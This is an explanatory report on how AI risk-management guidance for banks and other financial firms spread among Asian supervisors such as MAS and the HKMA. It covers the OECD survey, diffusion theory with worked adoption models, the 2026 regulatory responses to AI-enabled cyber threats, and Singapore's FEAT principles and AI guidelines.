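# How AI governance principles spread among financial regulators across Asia

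## Financial supervisors in Asia and their guidance on AI

A financial supervisor is a public authority that licenses, examines and can discipline banks, insurers, securities firms and other financial companies. In much of Asia it is the central bank. Since 2018, supervisors across the region have issued principles and guidelines on these firms' use of artificial intelligence (AI). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that also writes standards on AI, reviewed them in *Artificial Intelligence in Asia's Financial Sector* (2025). It found that supervisors use very different kinds of instrument but have much the same priorities: financial stability, market integrity, resilient operations and customer protection.

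Supervisors may have arrived at similar AI principles by borrowing from one another or from international bodies. Consultants and large banks, which work in many countries, may have spread the same ideas. Or each authority may have faced the same problem and reached a similar answer independently. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing who the authorities are, how far their documents bind banks, and which documents came first.

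### What a supervisor does

In *Tenets of Effective Regulation*, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which is both central bank and supervisor, distinguishes regulation from supervision. It defines regulation as making legally enforceable rules, and supervision as monitoring individual firms and assessing their risks, finances, governance and conduct. Guidance on AI belongs mostly to supervision, because firms learn from it what examiners will look for. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) describes its work similarly in *Banking Stability*. It authorises banks and deposit-takers and then supervises them so that they can withstand shocks, but it does not aim to remove all risk from the system.

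A bank routinely sends figures to its supervisor, answers questions and receives examiners, who read its policies, interview its staff and pull sample files. If software decides which customers get a loan, the examiners can ask who approved the software and what tests it passed.

In Singapore, MAS supervises all of finance. It began work in 1971 and took on insurance in 1977 and securities in 1984. Many other places built their authorities one at a time under separate laws, often after something had gone wrong. Hong Kong created the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) in 1989, after the stock market crash of 1987, and the HKMA in 1993. India has the Reserve Bank of India for banks, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) for markets and a separate insurance regulator. Indonesia moved partway towards Singapore's model. A 2011 law created the Financial Services Authority (OJK),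 which now supervises banks, insurers and securities firms, while Bank Indonesia, the central bank, kept monetary policy and payments. A single authority can more easily hold a whole financial group to one standard. Separate authorities tend to know their own sectors better, but their responsibilities can overlap.

In Hong Kong, the responsibilities of financial supervisors overlap. A bank that also deals in securities must register with the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which is ultimately responsible for that business. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) remains the bank's day-to-day "front line supervisor", as it explains in *Supervision of Regulated Activities of SFC-Registered Authorized Institutions* (2025). An AI system that recommends investments to the bank's customers could therefore concern both authorities. They also act separately on AI. At a bankers' lunch in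 September 2026, according to HKCNA's *香港金管局參與開發AI工具包 料明年推出* (2026), the head of the HKMA described a toolkit for judging whether an AI application is reliable. The head of the SFC told the same audience that the commission was considering whether firms needed further guidance on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little human direction. Anyone counting the places that have adopted AI guidance must therefore decide whether to treat Hong Kong as one case or more.

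### From discussion paper to statute

The weakest instrument is the discussion paper, in which a supervisor describes what firms are doing and asks for views. Japan's Financial Services Agency published one on AI in March 2025. Principles go further and state aims, usually without procedures for reaching them. The best-known Asian examples are the principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) that MAS issued in 2018. There are 14 of them, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*.

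An industry code applies to the members of a trade association, but it can still have official backing. In Taiwan, the OECD reports, the Financial Supervisory Commission directed industry associations to write their own rules on customer data and AI risk, and in Indonesia OJK itself issued a code for members of financial technology associations. Guidelines set out a supervisor's expectations in enough detail for an examiner to check whether a firm meets them.

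Binding rules rank above guidelines, and an authority makes them under powers granted by law. In Singapore they include "notices", and breaching one is a criminal offence, according to *Consequences of regulatory breach* by the law firm Baker McKenzie. Statutes rank highest. A legislature passes them, and they usually cover the whole economy. One example is Korea's framework act on AI, passed in 2024 to take effect in 2026.

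This ranking is by legal form, which is a poor guide to how much a bank must do to follow each document. Japan's AI Act of 2025 is a statute, but according to the OECD, its purpose is to support the development and use of AI rather than restrict it. A detailed guideline from a bank's own supervisor may well change the bank's practices more.

Labels can mislead too. In October 2026 the HKMA published what Yicai's *香港金管局公布“ART”框架 推动银行业负责任应用人工智能* (2026) describes as a framework to support responsible AI in banking, built on accountability, resilience and trust. In the headline of Compliance Week's *Hong Kong regulator sets accountability, resilience, trust rules for bank AI* (2026) the framework had become "rules". Even a single document can mix strengths. The HKMA explains in its *Supervisory Policy Manual* (2024) that "should" and "must" normally mark a minimum standard, while "may" and "are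 encouraged to" mark good practice. (In these Hong Kong papers "AI" is short for "authorized institution", a trap for anyone searching them by computer.)

### What happens to a firm that ignores guidance

Ignoring a MAS guideline is not a crime and brings no civil penalty, according to MAS's description of its instruments, which the compliance site AML-CFT reproduces. But how well a firm observes guidelines can affect MAS's overall assessment of its risk, and a firm that MAS considers risky can expect closer attention and more demands. For guidance on outsourcing, Baker McKenzie says MAS can also contact the firm's regulators in other countries and require the firm to change an arrangement with a supplier or bring the work back in-house. Such a requirement would strongly affect a bank that rents its AI from a technology company.

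The HKMA achieves a similar result in a different way. Its statutory guidelines do not themselves have the force of law, but in *Corporate Governance of Locally Incorporated Authorized Institutions* (2025) it warns that a bank's failure to meet the standards may call into question whether the bank still meets the minimum criteria for authorisation and whether individual directors are fit for their posts. A bank with a good reason to differ can adopt other measures with an equivalent effect, provided it tells the HKMA promptly and justifies them. The guideline is about governance in general, but it covers AI because the board must oversee every material risk the bank runs.

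Conventus Law notes that section 52 of Hong Kong's Banking Ordinance allows the HKMA to appoint a manager to run a bank that is in financial difficulty or fails to meet its statutory obligations. Ignoring AI guidance would not by itself meet that test. The HKMA's everyday leverage comes from banks needing its goodwill year after year.

### What a typical AI document contains

A medium-sized bank that lends to small shops might license a scoring model from a software company. The model uses an applicant's account history and mobile payment records to estimate the chance of default, and the bank refuses applicants whose estimate is above a cut-off. The OECD found lending to be the most common use of AI in Asian finance, partly because such models can score people and small firms with little credit history.

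Most guidance starts with the board, which approves the bank's policy on AI and makes sure that a named senior person is responsible for each model. The bank cannot blame the software if a model goes wrong. Staff list every model in use and rate its importance. A loan-scoring model rates high because it affects customers' livelihoods and the bank's losses.

Fairness is the hardest principle to define. The bank has to check whether the model turns away, say, women or migrants who would have repaid. Removing sex and origin from the data does not prevent this, because shopping habits or a home district can act as proxies for them. The check is also difficult because the bank knows which accepted applicants repaid, but not whether those it refused would have. Fairness can mean equal approval rates across groups or equal error rates, and a model often cannot achieve both. A document that lists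 "fairness" among its principles may let the bank choose between these definitions, so two supervisors can use the same word and accept different results.

Lenders need to explain an AI model's decisions to both applicants and examiners. A shopkeeper who is refused a loan needs the main reasons in plain words, and perhaps a hint of what would change the decision. An examiner needs to see how the model behaves across thousands of applications. Supervisors also expect the data to be accurate, lawfully used and suited to the cases where the model is used. Lenders may learn little about a village shop from payment records in the capital, or about a recession from records of a boom.

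The simplest form of human oversight is a loan officer who reviews borderline cases and can overrule the model's score. How well this works depends on the officer's time and training. An officer who approves 200 scores an hour has no time to review them properly. The bank should also be able to switch the model off and continue lending without it.

CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that, under the final guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), a firm stays accountable for AI that others develop, operate or provide. A bank that buys AI from a software company therefore needs a contract that gives it test results and warning of updates. A small bank may struggle to get these terms from a large supplier.

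Newer guidance arranges all this around the life of a system, from design and testing through launch and monitoring to retirement. Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management* lists the four parts of MAS's November 2025 draft: oversight, risk management systems and policies, controls over the life cycle, and the skills and capacity a firm needs. Nearly everything is subject to proportionality, meaning that controls should match the size of the firm and the risk of the use. The same bank would need only a much lighter check for AI that summarises its internal meetings.

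Much of this list is older than the current interest in AI. As part of model risk management, banks were checking the data behind statistical credit scores, testing the scores and letting officers override them long before 2018. Two supervisors who extended those practices to machine learning would produce similar documents without reading each other's.

### The OECD survey of early 2025

The widest comparison of Asian guidance comes from a survey the OECD ran in the first half of 2025. Fifteen jurisdictions answered: OECD members Japan and Korea, membership candidates Indonesia and Thailand, and Bangladesh, Cambodia, Hong Kong, India, Laos, Malaysia, Mongolia, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore and Chinese Taipei (the OECD's name for Taiwan). OECD staff added desk research on Fiji, Nepal, Sri Lanka and Viet Nam. The text of the report, *Artificial intelligence in Asia's financial sector*,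 therefore gives a total of 19 jurisdictions, while the abstract on its web page gives 15. The charts are labelled as survey data from 19 jurisdictions, although four of them never answered the survey. Neither the survey nor the desk research covered mainland China, which has the region's largest banking system.

A majority of the responding regulators had issued guidance specifically on AI in finance, or at least eight of fifteen if each jurisdiction counts once. That way of counting may be unsafe. The OECD's acknowledgements list an official of SEBI for India and the Securities Commission for Malaysia, but neither country's central bank. If those bodies also filled in the questionnaire, their answers may reflect securities firms more than banks.

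It is even less clear how many jurisdictions relied on technology-neutral rules, meaning existing law that applies whether a person or a machine makes the decision. The OECD writes "most" in its summary and "many" in the body of the report. It describes this approach in Japan, Korea, Singapore, Hong Kong, Malaysia and Chinese Taipei. It also describes the Philippines, Pakistan and Mongolia as having no AI-specific rules for finance, so firms there rely on general requirements or their own procedures. The two counts overlap because some jurisdictions, such as Singapore, have both AI guidance and technology-neutral rules.

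Only three jurisdictions, Chinese Taipei, Thailand and Viet Nam, planned binding laws on AI. The OECD presents all three as reported plans, but it covered Viet Nam through desk research. Each bill was to cover the whole economy, not just finance.

The OECD has a stake in its finding of shared priorities. It adopted its own AI Principles in 2019, and its report describes the Asian emphasis on transparency, accountability and human oversight as in line with them. The report then recommends the OECD principles to countries that are still starting out. Respondents knew the questionnaire came from the OECD, and two of them hoped to join the organisation, so their answers may also have leaned towards its principles. The finding is probably right but weak, because the law already requires most financial supervisors to pursue stability, sound markets and customer protection, and the same aims would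 appear in guidance on cloud computing. MAS published its principles in 2018, so it cannot have modelled them on the text the OECD adopted a year later.

### Timeline, 2018 to late 2026

The table includes two international documents, one from the OECD and one from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, because later supervisors could have drawn on them. For Singapore, RegAlert's *Governance regulation in Singapore* gives the date of the 2024 information paper, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert follows the guidelines from draft to final text. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) covers the toolkit that MAS wrote with 24 firms. The last entry is based on Lai's *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* (2026), which reported that the industry welcomed the HKMA's paper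 but that smaller banks could find its demands on model governance difficult.

| Date | Issuer | Document | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | MAS, Singapore | FEAT principles | OECD |
| 2019 | OECD | Recommendation on AI, containing the AI Principles | OECD |
| 2019 | HKMA, Hong Kong | Circular on consumer protection in banks' use of big data and AI | OECD |
| 2021 | IOSCO | Report on AI at market intermediaries and asset managers | OECD |
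| 2021 | Bank of Thailand | Consultation paper on AI in Thai banking | OECD |
| July 2021 | Korea | Financial Sector AI Guideline | OECD |
| August 2022 | Korea | Guide to developing and using AI in finance | OECD |
| April 2023 | Korea | Financial Sector AI Security Guideline | OECD |
| 2023 | Financial Supervisory Commission, Taiwan | Core principles and policies for AI | OECD |
| 2024 | Financial Supervisory Commission, Taiwan | Guidelines for AI in the financial industry | OECD |
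| 2024 | HKMA, Hong Kong | Circular on consumer protection and generative AI | OECD |
| 5 December 2024 | MAS, Singapore | Information paper on AI model risk management | RegAlert |
| 2025 | Bank Negara Malaysia | Discussion paper on AI in the financial sector | OECD |
| 2025 | OJK, Indonesia | AI governance framework for banks | OECD |
| March 2025 | Financial Services Agency, Japan | AI Discussion Paper, version 1.0 | OECD |
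| August 2025 | Reserve Bank of India | Committee report on responsible AI (FREE-AI) | OECD |
| September 2025 | Bank of Thailand | AI risk management guidelines | OECD |
| 13 November 2025 | MAS, Singapore | Draft guidelines on AI risk management | Digital Policy Alert |
| 20 March 2026 | MAS and 24 firms, Singapore | AI risk management toolkit | Mondo Visione |
| 7 October 2026 | MAS, Singapore | Final guidelines, taking effect in October 2027 and October 2028 | Digital Policy Alert |
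| 15 October 2026 | HKMA, Hong Kong | Framework on accountability, resilience and trust (ART) | Yicai |
| By 25 November 2026 | HKMA, Hong Kong | Paper on agentic AI | Lai |

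## Policy diffusion: four mechanisms and the rival explanation

Singapore published its FEAT principles in 2018, and nearly all the other AI guidance for finance in Asia came later. Other supervisors may have followed Singapore, or they may have come to the subject later without ever reading its principles, and the order of publication fits both explanations. Political scientists and sociologists have faced the same problem with tax reform, democracy and smoking bans, and they call the subject policy diffusion.

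### What counts as diffusion

In their *Introduction* to a set of articles on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) give the standard definition of diffusion, which occurs when a government's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". International organisations and private bodies can pass the influence on. One government's choice makes another more or less likely to make the same choice. For example, a policy that fails abroad may put others off. Gilardi (2016) points out that governments can also follow one another in dropping a policy.

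Simmons and colleagues take as their null hypothesis that each government decides independently, based on domestic conditions. Anyone who claims that AI guidance diffused therefore has to show that domestic conditions alone cannot predict which supervisors issued it and when.

Policy transfer is a narrower idea than diffusion because the borrowing must be deliberate. Dolowitz and Marsh (2000), in *Learning from abroad*, define it as the use of knowledge about policies, institutions or ideas from one political setting, past or present, to develop them in another. Stone (2003), drawing on their earlier work, lists its degrees, from direct copying through various blends to inspiration.

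Diffusion and transfer can occur separately. Suppose a central bank issues AI guidance because its own banks keep asking why the neighbouring country has some, but its staff write the text from scratch. This is diffusion without transfer, because the neighbour's choice only made adoption more likely. Now suppose another central bank had already decided to issue guidance, and its staff copied three paragraphs from Singapore's to save time. This is transfer without diffusion, because Singapore had not influenced the decision to issue guidance. Shared wording (text reuse) is therefore better evidence of transfer than of diffusion.

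Convergence is growing similarity over time, whatever the cause. Gilardi writes that convergence may prompt or complement a study of diffusion, but it is not what such a study measures. Supervisors can converge without ever reading each other's work. They can also move apart while watching each other closely, for example if one courts firms that find the other too strict.

The rival explanation to diffusion is common cause, in which regulators respond separately to the same pressures. Scholars call the difficulty of separating the two Galton's problem, after Francis Galton. In 1889 the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs across several hundred societies and treated each as independent evidence. Galton objected that some of them might have copied their customs from the same source. With AI guidance the usual worry is the opposite, that readers will assume similar documents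 were copied. Asian supervisors shared many circumstances that could have led them to similar guidance independently. Their banks began using machine learning for lending at about the same time, the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022 reached all of them at once, and many already had rules on model risk management to build on.

### Four reasons to follow another government

Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) sort the ways one government can influence another into coercion, competition, learning and emulation. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007) reviewed the evidence for each. An earlier article, *The Globalization of Liberalization* (Simmons and Elkins, 2004), made a simpler distinction between foreign choices that change what a government stands to gain from a policy, as in competition, and those that only give it information, as in learning.

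Coercion means that a stronger party attaches rewards or penalties to a policy. The usual example is a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that depends on economic reforms. To prove coercion, Simmons and colleagues require a researcher to identify the party applying the pressure, show that it wanted this particular policy, and show the channel through which it acted. They also describe a softer form, in which powerful countries settle on one approach, such as the Basel Accord on bank capital, and weaker countries are at a disadvantage if they stay outside. In Asia, Indonesia and Thailand have a reason to please the OECD, which they hope to join. Calling this coercion would require evidence that the OECD examined their guidance for banks and that membership depended at least partly on the result.

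Under competition, which works between equals, a government adopts a policy because a rival has done so and might otherwise take its business. Simmons and colleagues summarise research showing that developing countries were much more likely to sign bilateral investment treaties, which protect foreign investors, once their main competitors for trade and investment had signed them. The argument holds only if the policy moves business fairly soon and governments know who their rivals are. Hong Kong and Singapore certainly know that they are rivals, but it is much more doubtful that a bank would move a trading desk or a lending business because of AI guidelines, since wages, tax and access to customers matter more. Competition might still affect details, such as how long firms get to comply.

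Learning occurs when foreign experience changes a government's view of what a policy does. Simmons and colleagues describe the ideal version as Bayesian updating, in which an official revises their degree of belief in several hypotheses as results come in. For example, an official who thinks it 50% likely that AI inventories help examiners find bad models might move to 80% after two neighbours report that they did. Real officials have less time and attend to famous successes or to the countries they already talk to. They can also learn the wrong lesson. Simmons and colleagues describe a study of public employment cuts by Lee and Strang, which found that governments acted on evidence that the cuts helped growth and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors helped growth.

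Emulation does not require evidence about a policy's effects. A government adopts a policy because respected peers have it, or because experts and international bodies have made it part of what a modern state is expected to do. Shipan and Volden (2008) call this imitation in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, and distinguish it from learning by its focus on the actor rather than the action. Their example is a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. Emulation can also lead governments to adopt norms that they lack the means to carry out, a gap between policy and conduct known as decoupling.

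An older theory of organisations overlaps with this list. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field grow so alike. They called the process institutional isomorphism and attributed it to coercive pressure, imitation under uncertainty ("mimetic" isomorphism) and professionals' shared training and networks ("normative" isomorphism). Normative isomorphism can occur without diffusion. If risk managers in Bangkok and Seoul learned the same methods on the same courses, they may write similar guidance without either authority's choice having affected the other. By the definition above, that is a common cause, and it becomes diffusion only if the professionals pass on what another government has already decided.

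Applied to AI guidance, the theories lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Who adopts first | Whom they cite | What they change | Do they wait for results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Authorities that depend most on the stronger party | The stronger party's standard | Little in the parts that the stronger party checks | No, they work to its deadline |
| Competition | Close rivals, soon after one of them moves | The rival, or nobody | Costs to firms, such as deadlines and reporting | Only to see whether business moves |
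| Learning | Authorities with the staff to study foreign experience | Evaluations and examiners' findings | Whatever worked badly elsewhere | Yes |
| Emulation | Authorities that look up to the leader, soon after it acts | Prestigious peers and international bodies | Little beyond names and references to local law | No |
| Common cause | Authorities that meet the problem first or feel it most | The event and their own older rules | Each extends its own rules, so there is no foreign model to alter | No, foreign results play no part |

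Citations are probably the least reliable of these signs, because an official can cite the OECD out of courtesy or borrow from Singapore without citing anyone. Whether a supervisor waited for results is a more reliable sign. MAS's final guidelines only begin to take effect in October 2027, so a supervisor that adopts a close copy before then cannot have learned from their effects on banks. It could at most have learned from the consultation or from earlier Singaporean papers.

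Learning also requires data, and supervisors have little. Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic's Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reports on a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance that included 130 central banks and financial authorities. Only 24% of authorities collected data on how the industry uses AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. An authority that does not know which of its banks use AI can hardly tell a neighbour whether its guidance helped. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons found strong support for competition and emulation even with economic policies whose results are easier to measure. They concluded that textbook learning demands too much information. For AI guidance, emulation and partial, selective learning are more plausible than full Bayesian learning, though Simmons and colleagues admit that the first two are hard to tell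 apart.

### A yearly model of adoption

The standard statistical test follows each government year by year until it adopts the policy. Each row of data stands for one jurisdiction in one year, and the outcome is 1 if it adopted that year and 0 if it did not. After adoption the jurisdiction leaves the data, because it can no longer adopt for the first time. The researcher then estimates how the chance of adoption, *p*, varies with conditions at home and with what peers had done by the start of the year:

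log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × (peer has adopted) + *c* × (conditions at home)

The quantity *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of adoption, and *b* is the peer coefficient. The logarithm keeps the predicted chance between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, a supervisor whose peers have no AI guidance has a 5% chance of issuing its own in a given year, so the odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. If the peer coefficient is 0.7, a peer's adoption multiplies those odds by *e* to the power 0.7, or about 2.01, which raises them to 0.106. The probability is then 0.106 / 1.106, or about 9.6%, nearly double the original 5%. Over five years, the chance that the supervisor adopts at some point rises from about 23% to about 40%.

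Shipan and Volden applied a model of this kind to bans and limits on smoking in the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000. They covered laws on government buildings, restaurants and young people's access to tobacco, which gave them up to 34,415 observations. They used a separate measure for each mechanism. They measured learning by the share of the state's population that lived under such a law in other cities. They measured competition by comparing the city's population with that of cities within ten miles that had no such law, where smokers might go to eat instead. The measure of imitation was whether the nearest bigger city had acted, and the measure of coercion was state laws, including those that forbade local ones.

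A law in the nearest bigger city tripled the odds that a city would pass its own when imitation was the only mechanism in the model. With the other mechanisms included, the imitation coefficient fell to 0.456, which corresponds to an increase in the odds of about 58%. Much of what had looked like imitation was probably learning, from the bigger neighbour and from other cities. The imitation coefficient also dropped by nearly half when Shipan and Volden used the situation two years earlier as the predictor, while the coefficients for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. Bigger cities learned more readily than smaller ones. If the same is true of financial supervisors, large authorities will probably adapt foreign guidance, while small ones will probably copy it quickly or leave it alone.

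Shipan and Volden measure learning by how widely other cities had adopted a law, not by how well the law worked. They defend this because health research had shown smoking laws to be effective and cities rarely repealed them. Neither point has been established yet for AI guidance, so a study that reused the measure there would count regulators that adopted guidance because many others had, as well as those that learned from others' experience.

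The larger problem is that there are too few cases. The OECD's 19 jurisdictions and mainland China make 20. Tracking them from 2018 to 2025 gives at most 160 rows, and fewer once adopters drop out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 120 rows remain. In 60 of them no peer had adopted, and supervisors issued guidance in 3. In the other 60 a peer had adopted, and supervisors issued guidance in 6. The estimated peer coefficient is about 0.75, close to the true value in the example above. But its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 2.2, so the data would be consistent with a peer effect that halves the odds of issuing guidance or one that multiplies them by nine. Adding controls for income, the size of the banking sector and the type of supervisor would make the estimate even less precise.

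A shock that hits all supervisors at once is a more serious problem, because it can produce an apparent peer effect where none exists. Suppose an alarming event permanently raises every supervisor's yearly chance of adopting from 5% to 20%, and no supervisor pays attention to the others. A few adopt in the first year. From the second year on, the rest all have a peer that has adopted and a 20% chance of adopting, whereas before the event they had no such peer and a 5% chance. A researcher who compares those two periods will find the odds of adoption 4.75 times as high in the later one and report a peer coefficient of about 1.56, more than twice the real effect in the first example, even though there is no peer effect here.

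The usual remedy is to add a separate term for each year, which absorbs whatever affected everyone in that year. Shipan and Volden did this, and it worked because, in the same year, some cities had a bigger neighbour with a smoking ban and others did not. In Asian finance, many supervisors may look to the same leader. If every authority's relevant peer is Singapore, the peer variable changes from 0 to 1 for all of them on the same date, and no statistical method can separate its effect from that year's other events. A researcher could try to measure how close each authority is to Singapore, through trade, shared banks or staff exchanges. But with perhaps a dozen adoptions to explain, the choice of measure could easily determine the result. Adoption dates alone will not settle the question for AI guidance, so most of the evidence will have to come from drafts, interviews and the details of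 the texts.

### The cyber warnings of 2026

A test case arose in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced its AI model Claude Mythos Preview but held back a wide release. The model could find security holes that had gone undetected for years, and banks run a lot of old software. According to The Star's *Asia regulators raise scrutiny on banks amid Mythos AI fears* (2026), the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting that month. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency warned of such risks in an advisory on 15 April, without naming Mythos. On the same day, according to Korean press reports relayed by Murdoch and Ngui of Reuters, Korea's Financial Services Commission held an emergency meeting with security officers from banks and insurers.

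On 20 April, Murdoch and Ngui reported that the HKMA would form a public-private task force and introduce a framework for testing how banks recover from attacks, while MAS urged firms to find and fix vulnerabilities. A week later, Regulation Asia (2026) reported that Japan had launched a public-private task force and that India's finance ministry had told banks to share threat intelligence in real time.

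Formal documents took longer. On 2 June, the HKMA wrote to all banks in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026). It told them to reassess their defences on the assumption that attacks would become faster and larger, prepare for successful break-ins and check their suppliers. It also confirmed the creation of a Task Force on A.I.-Driven Cyber Risks. In July, MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore formed an AI-Driven Cyber and Technology Risk Taskforce, according to *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026).

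A common cause explains the burst of activity in April well. The authorities learned of the same threat within days of one another, and regulators far outside Asia were also questioning their banks. Korea held its meeting on the same day that Singapore issued its advisory, so there was almost no time for either to prompt the other. No regulator could have waited to see whether a foreign warning worked.

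The American meeting complicates this account. Foreign authorities chose to hold it, so if it led Asian supervisors to act when they otherwise would not have, then policy diffused from Washington. *Anthropic's Mythos is a warning shot* (2026), a commentary from Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, treated the meeting as a signal that other financial centres should heed. But the meeting and the news about the model came so close together that dates can hardly separate their effects. One would have to know, for example, whether the HKMA called its banks before it heard about the meeting.

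The form of the response is a better place to look for influence. Faced with the same threat, India ordered banks to share intelligence, Australian regulators said they were watching developments, and Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore set up bodies that joined officials with industry. Hong Kong announced its plan about three months before Singapore's taskforce appeared, which gave MAS ample time to notice it, and the two bodies have very similar names. But committees of officials and bankers are a routine answer to a new risk, and almost anyone naming one for this risk would use "AI", "cyber" and "risk". MAS had also been working with the Cyber Security Agency since April. Hong Kong may have influenced Singapore, but the names and dates are weak evidence for it.

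The evidence from Hong Kong's own documents is mixed. In its June letter the HKMA attributes the warning to AI firms and research institutes, builds on its existing cyber rules and names no foreign supervisor. This favours a common cause under the criteria in the table above, but it is weak evidence because a supervisor writing to banks has good reason to cite the rules they must already follow and little reason to credit a foreign supervisor. The HKMA also writes that its task force is meant partly to address information gaps caused by fast developments across jurisdictions, so it was plainly watching other countries.

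The case for influence is much stronger within Hong Kong. Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Regulators Call for Strengthened Cyber Resilience Against AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that the SFC sent its own circular to securities firms on 2 June. Two separate authorities are unlikely to have picked the same day by chance nearly two months after the news about Mythos, so they very probably coordinated. The SFC also had a local reason to act. Davis Polk's *Hong Kong SFC calls for enhanced cybersecurity measures to combat AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026) mentions a 27% rise in cybersecurity incidents over the year. Counting the two circulars as independent adoptions would repeat the mistake Galton found in Tylor's work.

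Showing influence between Hong Kong and Singapore would require evidence that separate reactions to Mythos could not explain. Minutes or drafts might show that MAS officials studied the Hong Kong task force before designing their own. The two task forces might share a feature that the threat did not require, such as the same unusual division into working groups. Across the region, supervisors with close ties to Hong Kong might have set up task forces sooner than others whose banks were just as exposed. Evidence of earlier planning would weaken the case for influence. The HKMA had its testing framework ready to announce within weeks of the news about Mythos, so work on it may well have started before the news. If planning papers from 2025 already proposed a task force in Singapore too, we could not tell from the order of the announcements who followed whom.

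## The guidance of Singapore and Hong Kong

Singapore and Hong Kong issued the region's first two sets of AI principles for finance. MAS published its FEAT principles in November 2018, and the HKMA sent its own principles to banks on 1 November 2019. Both authorities have since added longer guidance. If one authority borrowed from the other, the documents should show some sign of it.

### The FEAT principles of 2018

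MAS drew up the FEAT principles with an industry committee. The principles are voluntary and apply to decisions that firms make with AI or data analytics. Of the 14 principles, four concern fairness, two ethics, five accountability and three transparency.

Under the fairness principles, a firm should not systematically disadvantage any person or group unless it can justify the decision. It also has to justify using personal attributes, such as age or sex, as inputs to a model. The firm should regularly review its data and models for accuracy and unintended bias, and its decisions to check that the models behave as designed.

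Under the ethics principles, a firm's use of AI should align with its own values and codes of conduct, and AI decisions should meet at least the same ethical standard as human decisions. How demanding these principles are depends on the firm. For example, a bank whose loan officers had always judged applicants carelessly could easily meet the second one.

Accountability within the firm means that a suitable authority approves each use of AI, that managers and the board know about it, and that the firm is responsible for models it buys as well as those it builds. It also means giving customers a way to ask about a decision, appeal against it and have it reviewed. The reviewer should take into account any further information from the customer that the firm can verify. Under the transparency principles, firms should tell customers in general terms that they use AI and, on request, explain which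 data went into a decision, how the data affected it and what the decision may mean for the customer.

Five of MAS's 14 principles concern what a firm owes the people it makes decisions about. The 14 principles give much less guidance on how to build a model safely. A firm could follow all of them without keeping a list of its models, rating their risks or planning how to switch one off. An examiner would also have trouble checking whether a firm complies, since the principles include no test for whether a disadvantage is justified. MAS left such methods to later work with the industry, beginning with a consortium called Veritas.

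### Singapore's guidelines, from draft to final text

The Guidelines on AI Risk Management fill most of these gaps. MAS published a draft on 13 November 2025, after reviewing banks' practices in 2024, and issued the final text on 7 October 2026. The guidelines supplement rather than replace the FEAT principles, according to Baker McKenzie, so the 2018 text remains the main statement of what customers can expect.

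The guidelines cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* lists banks, insurers, capital markets intermediaries and payment services providers among the firms covered by the draft. Proportionality is very important because the same document applies to a payments start-up with 20 staff and the largest bank in the country.

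The final text keeps the draft's four main parts in the same order. Sections 3 and 4, on oversight and risk management systems, apply from 7 October 2027. Firms have until 7 October 2028 to meet Sections 5 and 6, on life-cycle controls and capability. The details below come from the draft, and MAS may have reworded individual controls before October 2026.

**Oversight.** The board and senior management are responsible for making sure that the firm's policies are adequate for identifying, assessing and reducing its AI risks. They should also foster a suitable attitude to risk among staff. Tan reports that, under the final guidelines, they should set a clear risk appetite, meaning how much risk the firm will accept. For a lender, that might be a limit on the share of loans that a model may approve without human review.

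A firm identifies where it uses AI, lists each use in an inventory and rates how much each one matters. Hogan Lovells gives three factors for the rating. Impact is the harm a failure could do to the firm, its customers and others. Complexity depends on the technology, the data and the application. Reliance is how much autonomy the firm gives the system and how closely people oversee it.

The loan-scoring model for small shops rates high on impact. Its rating on the other two factors depends on the bank. One bank might have officers read every file and use the score as a second opinion, while another decides nine in ten applications on the score alone. They could reasonably rate the same purchased model differently, and would then need to test it to different extents. An examiner who compared only their policies would see no difference between the two banks.

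The life-cycle controls, which run from the first idea for a system to its retirement, are the most detailed part of MAS's draft. Data should suit the purpose and represent the people the model will judge. The firm should decide how explainable each use has to be, and how thoroughly to test it, according to the use's rating. The people who oversee a system need the skills to notice a bad result and the authority to act on it. The firm should also limit access to the system's components and keep records good enough for an independent reviewer to understand how its staff built the model and potentially repeat the work. The controls also cover fairness, monitoring and the handling of changes.

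Under MAS's draft guidelines, a firm that uses third-party AI has to consider, among other things, how open the supplier is about how it dealt with the main risks. MAS gave third-party AI more prominence when it announced the final guidelines. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists it as one of four key expectations, alongside oversight, life-cycle risk management and proportionality, and CNA put it in the headline. Eight years earlier, the FEAT principles had already made firms accountable for models they bought. The newer guidance adds the work a firm must do before and after it signs a contract with a supplier.

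**Capability and capacity.** A firm needs to recruit and train staff who can competently develop and run its AI, and its technology needs to be adequately secure and resilient. This is harder for a small lender, which may have no one able to challenge what a software company says about its own model.

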